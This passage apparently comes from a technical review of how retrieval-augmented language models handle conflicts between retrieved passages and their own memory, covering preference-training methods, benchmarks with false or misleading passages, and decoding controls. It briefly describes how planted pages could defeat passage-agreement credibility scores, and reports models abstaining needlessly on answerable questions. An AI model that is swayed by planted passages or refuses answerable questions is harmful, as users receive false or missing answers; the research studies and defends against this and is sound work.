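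One PFaithBench example shows that the line between using a passage and relying on internal knowledge isn't always clear. An edited ConFiQA passage gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan, and Llama 3.3 70B answers "Catalan", while noting that this is odd for someone born in Cuba. When the sentence about her native language is removed, the model reasons from her birth in Havana, which the passage still mentions, and answers "Spanish". The researchers classify this as internal knowledge leaking into the answer. The model did use outside knowledge about Cuba, but it also used the passage, and the answer is true.

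In KnowPO's own example, the documents are about 1968 and the preferred answer is "Joe Biden". That answer was already out of date, so a refusal would have served the user better.

Whether falling back on memory or abstaining gives better answers depends on how often memory is right when retrieval fails. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) took questions from three datasets, retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each, and had GPT-4o judge whether the passages contained or implied the answer. They also tested whether each model could answer from memory. Of the questions that the passages couldn't answer, Llama 2 7B could answer 18% from memory, Llama 3 8B 28% and Llama 2 13B 32%. Always falling back on memory would have produced mostly wrong answers to these questions. Always abstaining would have lost all the correct ones, which amounted to between 11% and 18% of all the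 questions that memory or the passages could answer. These models are old, and newer ones would answer more questions from memory.

Sun and colleagues propose an intermediate rule, under which the model abstains only if both sources fail. They sort the training questions into four groups and build DPO pairs for each.

| Who has the answer | Preferred answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | The true answer | A refusal |
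| Memory only | The true answer | A refusal, or a wrong answer given after reading the passages |
| Passages only | The true answer | A refusal, a wrong answer given despite the passages, or a wrong answer from memory |
| Neither | A refusal | A wrong answer with or without the passages, or the true answer |

In the last group, even the true answer is a rejected response, because the model would have no basis for giving it. The groups depend on what a particular model can recall, so developers have to sort the questions again for each model.

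A Llama 2 7B model that earlier training had made better at handling noisy passages initially never abstained. After training on 10,000 pairs, with added loss terms for imitation and for predicting a question's group, it abstained on 65.0% of the questions that neither source could answer. The share of all questions that it either answered correctly or justifiably refused rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. However, the share it answered correctly among questions that at least one source could answer fell from 70.2% to 63.7%, and 38% of its refusals were unnecessary.

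They also trained a version that abstained whenever the passages lacked the answer, which is PFaithBench's rule. It correctly answered only 43.4% of the questions that memory alone could answer, against 68.9% for the full method, and its overall score was 58.9%. The scoring gives credit for answers from memory, so it was bound to favour the full method somewhat. In a system meant to answer only from a company handbook, those answers would count as errors.

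*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested the same standard on questions about the video game Minecraft. The 300 unanswerable questions concern features that appeared on the game's wiki after the document collection's cut-off and, as far as the researchers could tell, after the models were trained. The 700 answerable questions draw on older pages. Models could use both their memory and the passages, and an abstention was correct only if it said that the information was missing.

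One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, in thinking mode, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points. The correct figure is 4. An item's absence from a passage is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, particularly if the document collection is out of date.

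Passages that are related to the question but don't answer it made abstention harder. Each question begins with a short scenario from the older pages, which leads the retriever to familiar material. Removing the scenarios raised the average rate of correct abstention across ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%. When models could request more passages, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4% over all 40 combinations of model and thinking mode, and accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed.

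Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that had been trained to abstain. One was the 3-billion-parameter version of Trust-Align, which learned from preference pairs to answer only from documents. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Poor retrieval can explain little of this low attempt rate, because the retriever returned the page with the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions. All three models abstained correctly more often but gave fewer answers, and none clearly improved on the best trade-offs between answering and abstaining among the other models.

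## Teaching the model to reject false passages

After KnowPO, or the training in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, a model still follows a false passage that answers the question. To teach it to reject such passages, developers need to swap the two answers in ConFiQA's pairs, so that the preferred answer is the one the model remembers. Training only on swapped pairs could teach a model to ignore every passage, so developers mix them with pairs in which the passage is right.

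Developers can label these pairs because they choose questions whose answers they already know. A model in use has no such labels, so in training it has to learn some sign that separates true passages from false ones. The three methods below differ mainly in which signs their pairs let the model learn.

### Reasoning about confidence

Huang and colleagues want models to answer correctly whatever the passage contains, so they have the model write out its reasons before choosing an answer. The model first answers the question twice, once from memory and once from the passage. It then recalls the facts behind its answer from memory, checks the passage against them, and picks one of the two answers.

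In the two worked examples in their prompt, the model decides whether to accept a passage by how much detail it can recall in support of its own answer. In the first, a passage gives London as the capital of France. The model's remembered answer is Paris, and it can recall supporting facts such as the location of the president's residence and the National Assembly, so it rejects the passage. The second example asks for Paul Caillaud's occupation. The model's remembered answer is "football player", but it can't name a team he played for, while the passage gives his dates, his party and his time as mayor of La Roche-sur-Yon. The model therefore accepts the passage's answer that he was a pharmacist and politician.

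Llama-3-8B was poor at rejecting false passages when it had only the prompt. Asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, it correctly recalled that Richard J. Daley ran Chicago from 1955 to 1976. But the passage said Philadelphia, and the model answered "Philadelphia", reasoning that it had no information about Daley being mayor anywhere else.

Their training method, confidence reasoning direct preference optimization (CR-DPO), uses pairs of reasoning texts:

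1. The researchers pick a case in which only one source is right. Either the model's memory is wrong and the passage is correct, or the reverse.
2. They tell the model which source is right and ask it to explain why. This explanation becomes the preferred answer.
3. They tell it the opposite and again ask for an explanation, which becomes the rejected answer.
4. In training, the input doesn't reveal which source is right.

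For each case they sample two such pairs, using different prompts and worked examples. They discard preferred explanations that don't end in the true answer. In one version of the data, this removed only 375 of 17,895. They also add a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred explanation.

Both explanations come from the same model and the same kind of prompt, so it should be hard to tell from style which one is preferred. But each explanation justifies a conclusion the model was given in advance, so training could improve its arguments more than its judgement. The explanations do seem to help, since training on final answers alone lowered the average score by 7.5 points in the researchers' comparisons. Replacing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred explanations lowered it by 5.5 points. Explanations written by GPT-4o worked slightly worse than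 the model's own, probably because they relied on facts that Llama-3-8B didn't know.

### Mistakes that people made on Reddit

Most of the false passages in these experiments are true passages that a language model has edited. To see how models handle ordinary human error, Huang and colleagues built RedditQA from Reddit posts containing factual mistakes. Software first selected posts that made factual claims. GPT-4o then flagged the doubtful ones and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, with the true answer, the post's wrong answer and two other wrong answers. Another model checked that each post supported its wrong answer. Finally, human annotators compared everything with reliable sources and fixed or discarded the faulty items.

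One post claims that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year. The annotator narrowed the question to 2010–2020, and the correct answer, based on official figures, is 10,000 to 20,000. Another question, about the price of storage upgrades for a MacBook Air, was removed because prices change and differ between countries. Only 226 questions remained, and 176 of them formed the test.

GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly from memory but only 12.5% after reading these posts, which is worse than guessing at random among four options.

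The next table shows Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy on RedditQA and five other question sets, before and after CR-DPO. The "before" results use a plain prompt that tells the model to use the document.

| Question set | From memory | Correct passage, before → after | Wrong passage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 → 85.3 | 12.0 → 61.0 |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 98.3 → 89.3 | 14.3 → 42.7 |
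| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 87.3 → 76.3 | 12.0 → 36.0 |
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 89.8 → 87.5 | 9.7 → 71.6 |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 91.3 → 70.0 | 2.7 → 29.3 |
| ClashEval | 19.3 | 88.0 → 86.3 | 10.7 → 13.3 |
| Average | 47.4 | 91.8 → 82.5 | 10.2 → 42.3 |

When given wrong passages, the trained model answered an average of 42.3% of questions correctly, close to the 47.4% ceiling set by its memory. It also resisted wrong passages in other styles. On the RedditQA questions, the untrained model answered 3.4% correctly when shown an invented encyclopedia article with made-up citations, while the trained model answered 72.2% correctly. When shown ten rewordings of the same false claim in a row, the trained model answered 73.0% correctly.

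CR-DPO scores 9 points lower than the plain prompt on correct passages, which the model now sometimes rejects. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often passages are correct. Using the averages in the table, the two score the same when about 77% of passages are correct. If 90% are correct, the plain prompt scores about 84% and CR-DPO about 78%. If 60% are correct, CR-DPO scores 66% and the plain prompt 59%. A developer with a good document collection would therefore lose accuracy by using CR-DPO.

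The benefit was also smaller on questions unlike those in training. On FreshQA and ClashEval, the only two sets that contributed no training examples, the trained model averaged 49.7% and 49.8% over correct and wrong passages, compared with 47.0% and 49.4% for the plain prompt.

A much simpler rule came fairly close to CR-DPO, averaging 58.7% over all six sets against CR-DPO's 62.4%. The rule keeps the remembered answer if the model gives it a probability above 50% and otherwise uses the passage's answer.

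Stronger models may not need the training. Warning GPT-4o mini that the document might be unreliable, and placing the question before the document, raised its accuracy on the false Reddit posts from 12.5% to 79.0%. Its accuracy on correct passages fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. The order mattered in an early test on the false posts, where GPT-4o mini scored 78.8% with the question first and 46% with the document first.

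### Pairs from answers with and without retrieval

In CR-DPO, the researchers supply a correct or a wrong passage for each question. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, let the retriever supply the passages and look for cases in which they helped or hurt. RPO stands for retrieval preference optimization. The model answers each question once with retrieved text and once without, and the researchers compare both answers with the known correct one. They keep only the questions on which exactly one answer is right:

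- If the model was wrong from memory and right with the retrieved text, the answer given with the text is preferred. The text must also contain the correct answer, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.
- If the model was right from memory and wrong with the retrieved text, the remembered answer is preferred.

They first use these questions for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then answers all the questions again, and its new answers supply the pairs for preference training.

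Nobody edits the passages, so the cases in the second group come from ordinary retrieval. Their passages are presumably more often off topic or easy to misread than false. RPO may therefore teach a model to resist distracting passages more than to recognise false ones.

#### Does DPO fail on retrieved passages?

Yan and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO can't handle such pairs properly. One of their arguments concerns the term in DPO's derivation that cancels when two answers share an input. This term, $\beta \log Z$, adds up contributions from every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Suppose, however, that the remembered answer $y_p$ has only the question $q$ as its input, while the passage-based answer $y_n$ has the question and the retrieved text $D$. Subtracting the rewards then leaves

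$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid q,D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n\mid q,D)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_p\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_p\mid q)} + \beta\big[\log Z(q,D) - \log Z(q)\big]$$

and the last bracket doesn't vanish.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only when the two answers in a pair have different inputs. In Context-DPO, both answers about Bobby Moore follow the same passage and question. In KnowPO, both follow the same four documents, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, so the term cancels in both methods. RPO's own loss also computes both answers' probabilities with the retrieved text in the input.

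Yan and colleagues' other main argument applies even when the inputs match. After reading a false passage, a model may assign the remembered answer a very low probability. Suppose the passage's answer has a log-probability of −1 nat and the remembered answer −13. If training can move each by at most 5 nats, they end at −6 and −8, and the model still repeats the false answer. They conclude that DPO may leave a model with its old preference even when it trains on the right pairs.

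Context-DPO also struggles with firmly remembered facts, and a smaller $\beta$ or longer training helps here too. The fixed limit on how far each answer can move is only an assumption, since DPO's penalty limits how far the model departs from the reference on average. In the MIST experiments described below, ordinary DPO with matching inputs still corrected more than half of one model's failures.

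#### The term for retrieved text

RPO keeps the DPO formula and adds a term that measures how training has changed the probability of the retrieved text itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,] \pm \beta\,h(D)\big)\Big], \qquad h(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D\mid q)}$$

The sign is plus when the preferred answer came from the retrieved text and minus when it came from memory. Training therefore raises the probability of helpful text given the question and lowers that of misleading text. This is meant to teach the model to evaluate the text as it reads, without a separate checking step. Dividing by the length $|D|$ keeps a long document from outweighing a short answer.

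The derivation of this term is not entirely consistent. If both answers share the retrieved text, as they do in the rest of the formula, the text's probability should cancel too. The term remains only if the remembered answer is treated as having no retrieved text, and then that answer's gain should be calculated without the text. The term is better seen as a practical addition that only the results can justify.

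These results are for Llama 2 7B, in per cent. The last column shows a test on PopQA in which every retrieved passage was wrong.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB | PopQA, all passages wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 18.6 |
| SFT | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 | 19.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 19.3 |
| SFT, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 | 23.5 |

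With ordinary retrieval, RPO beat DPO by 1 to 6 points, and on Natural Questions DPO had already achieved most of the gain. When every passage was wrong, SFT and DPO made almost no difference, while RPO added about 5 points. The RPO-trained model still answered wrongly more than three quarters of the time. Its memory could not have helped much, because these PopQA questions are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

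The DPO model in this comparison was trained on the same mixed pairs as RPO, including those that favour memory, so its score of 19.3% doesn't measure the effect of one-sided training. A model trained only on pairs like ConFiQA's would probably do worse, because those pairs never favour rejecting a passage.

### Four versions of the same question

RPO selects cases by whether the model's answer was right, so helpful and misleading passages appear with different questions. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* keeps the question the same and changes only what accompanies it. Its benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions, of which 800 come from existing tests of reasoning and knowledge and 200 are new. Each one appears in four versions:

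- *Clean:* the question alone.
- *Misleading:* the question with a hint that supports a plausible wrong answer.
- *Correct:* the question with a similar hint that supports the right answer.
- *Irrelevant:* the question with related text that doesn't help.

One question asks which pack of a product is the best value: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The misleading version adds that a solutions PDF marks the 3-pack as the answer. The correct version says the PDF marks the 24-pack, and the irrelevant version says the entry is missing.

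The main measure is the flip rate (SC2W in the paper), the share of questions a model gets right in the clean version but wrong in the misleading one. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.0% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

#### One pair in four settings

The training method, selective context preference optimization (SCOPE), uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers take new questions and look for hints that fool the model. The rejected answer is the model's wrong response to a question with the misleading hint. The preferred answer is normally its correct response to the same question without the hint. If the model has no correct response, the researchers give it a private note to help it produce one, and discard responses that mention the note.

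They then use the same two answers with all four versions of the question. Each version contributes a quarter of the training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCOPE}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{misleading}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{irrelevant}}\big)$$

Each part is the ordinary DPO loss. The answers are the same in every version, so their length and style can't indicate what kind of hint the model has received.

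The table compares SCOPE with simpler remedies on two small models. The figures are percentages, and a lower flip rate is better.

| Model and remedy | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
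| DPO, misleading version only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| DPO, misleading version only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

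All the remedies reduced the effect of misleading hints by about the same amount, and a warning in the prompt did nearly as well as training. SCOPE's advantage is that it did not hurt performance in the other three versions. For Qwen3-4B, it corrected 188 of the 331 answers that misleading hints had flipped.

Training Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on the misleading versions alone lowered its accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%, well below the 70.9% it scored with no hint. The model had learned to avoid the answers that hints supported, even when these were right, rather than just ignore the hints. ConFiQA's pairs encourage the opposite habit. Qwen3-4B lost only 2.7 points in the same test. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to say why the two models differed so much.

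#### Whether the pairs require the hints

Training on the SCOPE pairs discourages a model from contradicting correct hints but does little to discourage it from ignoring all hints. For 1,311 of the 1,393 Qwen3-4B training questions, the preferred answer was the model's own answer to the clean version. A model that ignored every hint would give that answer in all four versions and satisfy 94% of the pairs. To require the model to use correct hints, the training set would need more questions that the model can't answer without them.

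The trained models still used correct hints. After training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.0 points higher with a correct hint than with none, down from 9.0 before training, and Qwen3-4B scored 3.1 points higher, down from 3.6. The short training run of 300 steps may have helped preserve this.

MIST also differs from fact retrieval because many of its questions contain everything needed to answer them, whereas a model can't calculate who runs a company. Before SCOPE training, Qwen3-4B accepted the PDF's answer, the 3-pack, but afterward it worked out the unit prices ($1.75, $2.00 and $1.50) and chose the 24-pack. The trained model still failed on some problems of this kind, such as when it repeated a search snippet's wrong total for splitting a restaurant bill.

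### What could tell a model that a passage is false

The training methods can only strengthen a model's use of already available evidence about whether a passage is false. The main candidates are the model's confidence in its own answer, agreement among the passages, and the credibility of the source.

#### The model's own confidence

Huang and colleagues measured how well an answer's probability separates right answers from wrong ones, where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance. For answers from memory, Llama-3-8B averaged about 75% over the six question sets and GPT-4o about 80%. For answers based on a passage, both averaged about 54%. A clearly written false passage produces a confident answer, so the model's confidence after reading is almost no help in judging whether the passage is true. Its confidence before reading is a useful but imperfect sign.

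Turning that confidence into a decision is hard because the best cut-off for keeping the remembered answer differed between question sets. The researchers tried training Llama-3-8B to judge whether its own answers were correct. This helped on some question sets, but on RedditQA the accuracy of its judgements fell from 78% to 33% because it marked most of its right answers as wrong.

#### Agreement among passages

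A system that retrieves several passages can compare them with each other. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, score each passage by how closely its meaning matches the others, without any human labels or training of the language model. They convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and imagine an unseen "true" document with a vector of its own. If the passages depart from the truth independently of each other, the expected squared distance between any two of them is the sum of their distances from the true document. Writing $\delta_{ij}$ for that expected distance, any three passages give three equations, and solving them gives the distance of passage $i$ from the truth:

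$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk})$$

Passage $i$ gets a credibility score of $1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the truth. Suppose passages A and B are 2 apart and C is 6 from each. Then A and B are each 1 from the truth and score 1, while C is 5 away and scores 0.2. For each passage, the system can put a label of low, medium or high credibility in the prompt, or use the score to adjust the model's attention to it.

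With the scores in the prompt, Mistral 7B improved from 60.3% to 63.5% on PopQA and from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Gemma 7B gained 21.5 points on PopQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA.

The scores don't depend on why A and B agree. In the example, they would be the same if one person had planted both A and B and only C were genuine. Adila and colleagues state that the method can fail when more than half of the passages are unreliable, but they expect this to be rare. They tested it by replacing the correct answer with another word of the same type in 20% to 80% of PopQA's passages. As the share rose, the distances between genuine and altered passages became similar, and the scores no longer separated the two. An attacker could create this situation by planting several pages for one question.

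#### The credibility of the source

Models already react to a claim's apparent source. The next table shows the flip rates (in per cent) in MIST for five kinds of misleading hint.

| Apparent source of the hint | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with SCOPE | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 60.9 | 30.4 | 18.3 |
| Retrieved document | 52.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Search snippet | 41.6 | 17.4 | 13.3 |
| Forum post | 15.8 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
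| User's belief | 14.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Different questions carried different kinds of hint, so some of these gaps may come from the questions. Trusting an answer key over a forum post is normally sensible, but every hint here was wrong, and the official-sounding ones misled the model most. Anyone can write "according to the answer key" in a document, so a label inside the text is weak evidence of authority.

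A retrieval system could instead supply the publisher or web address. Huang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because many online sources are anonymous and claims are often repeated several times before they reach the page the retriever finds. They prefer to have the model check passages against its own knowledge.

### When the model's memory is out of date

That advice fails when the model's knowledge is old. In the Twitter example, the model still remembers Jack Dorsey as chief executive after Parag Agrawal has replaced him. Suppose the retriever returns four older articles that name Dorsey and one new report that names Agrawal. The new report is right, but none of the three signs favours it:

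- The model's confidence in "Dorsey" is high, and it can recall plenty of true supporting facts about his time in charge. The reasoning that CR-DPO teaches would count these against the new report.
- Four of the five passages agree on Dorsey, so a score like CrEst's would probably rate the new report as the least credible.
- The older articles may come from the same respected newspapers as the new one. A good source makes it likely that an article was true when it appeared, but not that it is still true.

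None of these signs shows whether a fact has changed since training. Suppose a model is right on 90 of the 100 answers it is most sure of when training ends. If a tenth of those facts then change, it is right on about 81, but it is just as confident because its weights are the same. If it kept its confident answers whenever a passage disagreed, it would reject true passages about the facts that had changed.

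FreshQA gives some evidence of this, since many of its questions have answers that change over time. With correct passages, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 91.3% under the plain prompt and 70.0% after CR-DPO, a drop of 21 points, compared with at most 11 on the other five question sets. Accuracy was even lower, at 66.0%, with the same comparison prompt and no training, so the training itself did not cause the drop. The cause seems to be asking the model to weigh a correct passage against its memory, which was right on only a third of these questions. FreshQA also includes stable facts and questions that need several steps, so out-of-date memory may not explain the whole drop.

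The results of the other two methods are less informative about this problem. MIST's annotators rejected questions whose answers depend on unstable facts, such as current news or live prices, so its good results don't show how it handles out-of-date memory. RPO did well on RGB, which uses recent news, but a model may have no memory of a new event, and so no old answer that conflicts with the passage. RPO's training labels could even make the problem worse. They come from Natural Questions, which dates from 2019, so where an answer has changed since then, an up-to-date passage would count as wrong and an old memory as right.

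The passage's date would help where the three signs don't. If a reliable report appeared after the model's training ended, and the question is about something that changes, such as who runs a company, the model's confidence should count for little. It should still count for a lot on a question like the capital of France. Developers could build preference pairs that favor the passage in the first case and the remembered answer in the second. The date would have to come from the retrieval system, because whoever writes a planted page can put any date on it.

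## Letting an instruction decide which source wins

The methods in the previous section all train models to give true answers, so they suit a web search assistant better than one that must follow a shop's returns policy. A single model can do both jobs only if it has some signal of which one it is doing. Developers can provide that signal in the prompt, by adjusting how the model chooses each word, or by training the model to follow instructions about which source to use.

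### Prompts that favour the passage

The early prompts reworded the question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tried several wordings on GPT-3.5. An attributed prompt adds "based on the given text" to the question. An opinion-based prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that people can answer factual questions from memory but have to read Bob's words to learn what Bob thinks. The opinion-based wording also lets the model follow a false passage without giving a false answer, since "London" is the wrong capital of France but may be a correct report of Bob's opinion.

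They replaced the answers in Natural Questions passages and kept only the questions that the model could answer from memory. GPT-3.5 gave the substituted answer 59.0% of the time with a plain prompt, 71.9% with the attributed prompt and 79.4% with the opinion-based prompt. On unedited passages, the opinion-based prompt lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Bi and colleagues later compared Context-DPO with the attributed prompt and with the opinion-based prompt plus a written instruction. The table shows $P_c$, in per cent, on ConFiQA's single facts.

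| Model | Plain prompt | Attributed | Opinion and instruction | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 25.7 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 44.4 | 60.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 38.3 | 58.0 | 74.3 |

Training beat the better prompt by 15 to 37 points, and both prompts made Llama3-8B worse. The gap was smaller for Llama2-7B on chains in which every fact was false, where it reached 50.7% with the combined prompt and 52.7% after training. The models and prompts are old now, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

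A strict instruction can also make models abstain more often when a passage doesn't apply to the question. In Wang and colleagues' MisleadQA test, models given only a true passage about the wrong year, place or person abstained 12% of the time with the original prompt and 78% when told to answer only from applicable passages.

### Prompts that favour memory

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models questions about news events and gave them the same false passages under prompts that ranked the passage and the model's own knowledge differently. One question asked who Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, and the passage falsely named Julián Castro. The baseline prompt told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge. A second prompt, Verify, told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy and then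 use it as the main basis for the answer.

The Verify prompt made the models more likely to give false answers. On 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training ended, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7% of the time with the baseline prompt and 74.8% with Verify. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. A coherent false passage can pass the prompt's check, and the prompt then gives it priority. Verify also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained more.

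A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and gave the model's own knowledge precedence. It restored 546 of the 552 answers that GPT-5.1 got right with the baseline prompt but lost to the false passage with Verify, and 611 of 707 for o4-mini. Accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the baseline. The prompts differ in several ways besides the priority rule, so the experiment doesn't show that any single sentence caused these changes.

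Giving memory priority helps little when the model has no memory of the event. On questions about events after its training, o4-mini repeated the false answer 75.2% of the time with the third prompt, compared with 82.3% with the baseline.

Instructions worked less well in *Task Matters*. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose the right option 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly. The plausible passages came from datasets whose questions can have more than one acceptable answer, so they may have been more persuasive than Lai and Huang's invented news.

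Allowing a model to use its own knowledge has even less effect. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model were given questions they had already answered correctly without supplied facts. When the input included a wrong fact and the prompt permitted outside knowledge, they answered only 8.2% and 12.0% correctly. The Qwen model mostly copied the wrong fact, and the Llama model mostly abstained. The paper's method therefore has the model write down what it knows in a separate step, before it looks for an answer in the supplied facts.

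### Adjusting each word

Jin and colleagues also found that prompts alone were too weak. They told five open models to prioritize the true answer because the passages might mislead. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 92.8% of one set of questions without a passage, but only 36.0% with a false passage.

Their remedy, Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), needs no training. The prompt puts the model in strict mode or truth mode, and IGD calculates three versions of the next-word probabilities. The user version uses the full prompt. The passage version uses only the most relevant snippet and an instruction to follow it. The memory version uses no passage and averages the probabilities from three differently worded prompts.

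IGD first drafts a short answer from the passage and another from memory. It returns the remembered answer immediately if the memory drafts mostly agree, the memory version finds that answer at least three times as likely as the passage's (after adjusting for length), and the user version doesn't prefer the passage's answer. Otherwise it corrects the user version one word at a time:

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{passage}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

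A positive $\lambda$ favours the passage, a negative one favours memory, and zero changes nothing. Suppose a passage gives London as the capital of France. London has a probability of 60% and Paris 30% under the user version, 80% and 10% under the passage version, and 10% and 80% under the memory version. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ makes London 16 times as likely as Paris, while $\lambda = -0.5$ makes Paris 4 times as likely as London.

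IGD sets $\lambda$ separately for each word and keeps it at zero while the passage and memory versions roughly agree. When they disagree, the direction of the correction depends on the mode and on how confident each version is. The passage starts with a weight of 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. IGD then weakens the correction if the source it favours looks unreliable, for example because the memory drafts differ.

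A large enough difference in confidence can therefore override the mode. In truth mode, IGD leans towards the passage if the passage version is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as confident as the memory version. In strict mode, the memory version wins only if it is more than nine times as confident. The lower threshold in truth mode is a weakness because, as Huang and colleagues found, a clearly written false passage makes a model confident.

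The next table shows Qwen2.5-14B's percentage of correct answers when Jin and colleagues removed parts of the method. When a passage is false, an answer counts as correct in strict mode if it matches the passage, and in truth mode if it is true.

| Part removed | Strict, genuine passages | Strict, false passages | Truth, genuine passages | Truth, false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 90.1 | 81.4 | 73.7 |
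| Word-by-word correction | 86.9 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 52.8 |
| Choice between whole answers | 85.8 | 86.0 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
| Starting weight for the mode | 86.6 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 63.1 |
| Two of the three memory prompts | 86.1 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 54.5 |

Removing the word-by-word correction lowered accuracy the most, from 73.7% to 52.8% on false passages in truth mode. Using a single memory prompt lowered it almost as much, so the method depends heavily on getting a stable answer from memory.

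With the truth instruction alone, the same model averaged 86.2% on genuine passages and 30.0% on false ones. IGD therefore scored 4.8 points lower on genuine passages and 43.7 points higher on false ones, which gives it the higher overall average if more than about 10% of passages are false. This threshold is rough because the genuine and false passages accompanied different questions.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the settings are a compromise. A stronger correction, or a lower starting weight for the passage in truth mode, recovers more true answers when the passage is false but loses more when it is genuine. They use the same settings for every question and suggest that future work could learn the right strength for each case. IGD also calculates five sets of probabilities for each corrected word, and it can't work with a service that returns only text.

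*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) offers a simpler control, a single number that sets how much a model relies on memory. The memorization ratio on substituted Natural Questions rose roughly linearly as the researchers raised this number. A developer could choose one value for a product manual and another for web search, but would need a separate way to detect which of the two a user wanted.

### Training a model to switch

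In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer from either a passage or their own knowledge, depending on the instruction. Each passage and question appeared twice, once with an instruction to use only the passage and once with an instruction to ignore it. If the passage placed Paris in England, the target answer was "England" under the first instruction and "France" under the second.

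Supervised training used 2,048 examples drawn from false paragraphs written by a language model. Minder and colleagues measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always copies the passage or always ignores it scores zero.

Models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families reached 85% to 95% on new questions of the same kind. Llama 3.1 8B did somewhat worse on questions that needed an extra reasoning step, and much worse on arithmetic in which the passage redefined a number. Training with written instructions also transferred poorly to prompts that expressed the choice as a context weight of 0 or 1.

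The researchers then found a single direction in Llama's internal activations that tracked which source the model was using. When they removed the instruction and set the value along this direction themselves, the trained model reached 83% pair accuracy. The ordinary instruction-tuned model reached 73%, far more than with the written instruction. Training seems to connect the instruction to a mechanism the model already has. This fits Pandere and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning mostly changed the strength of existing attention heads.

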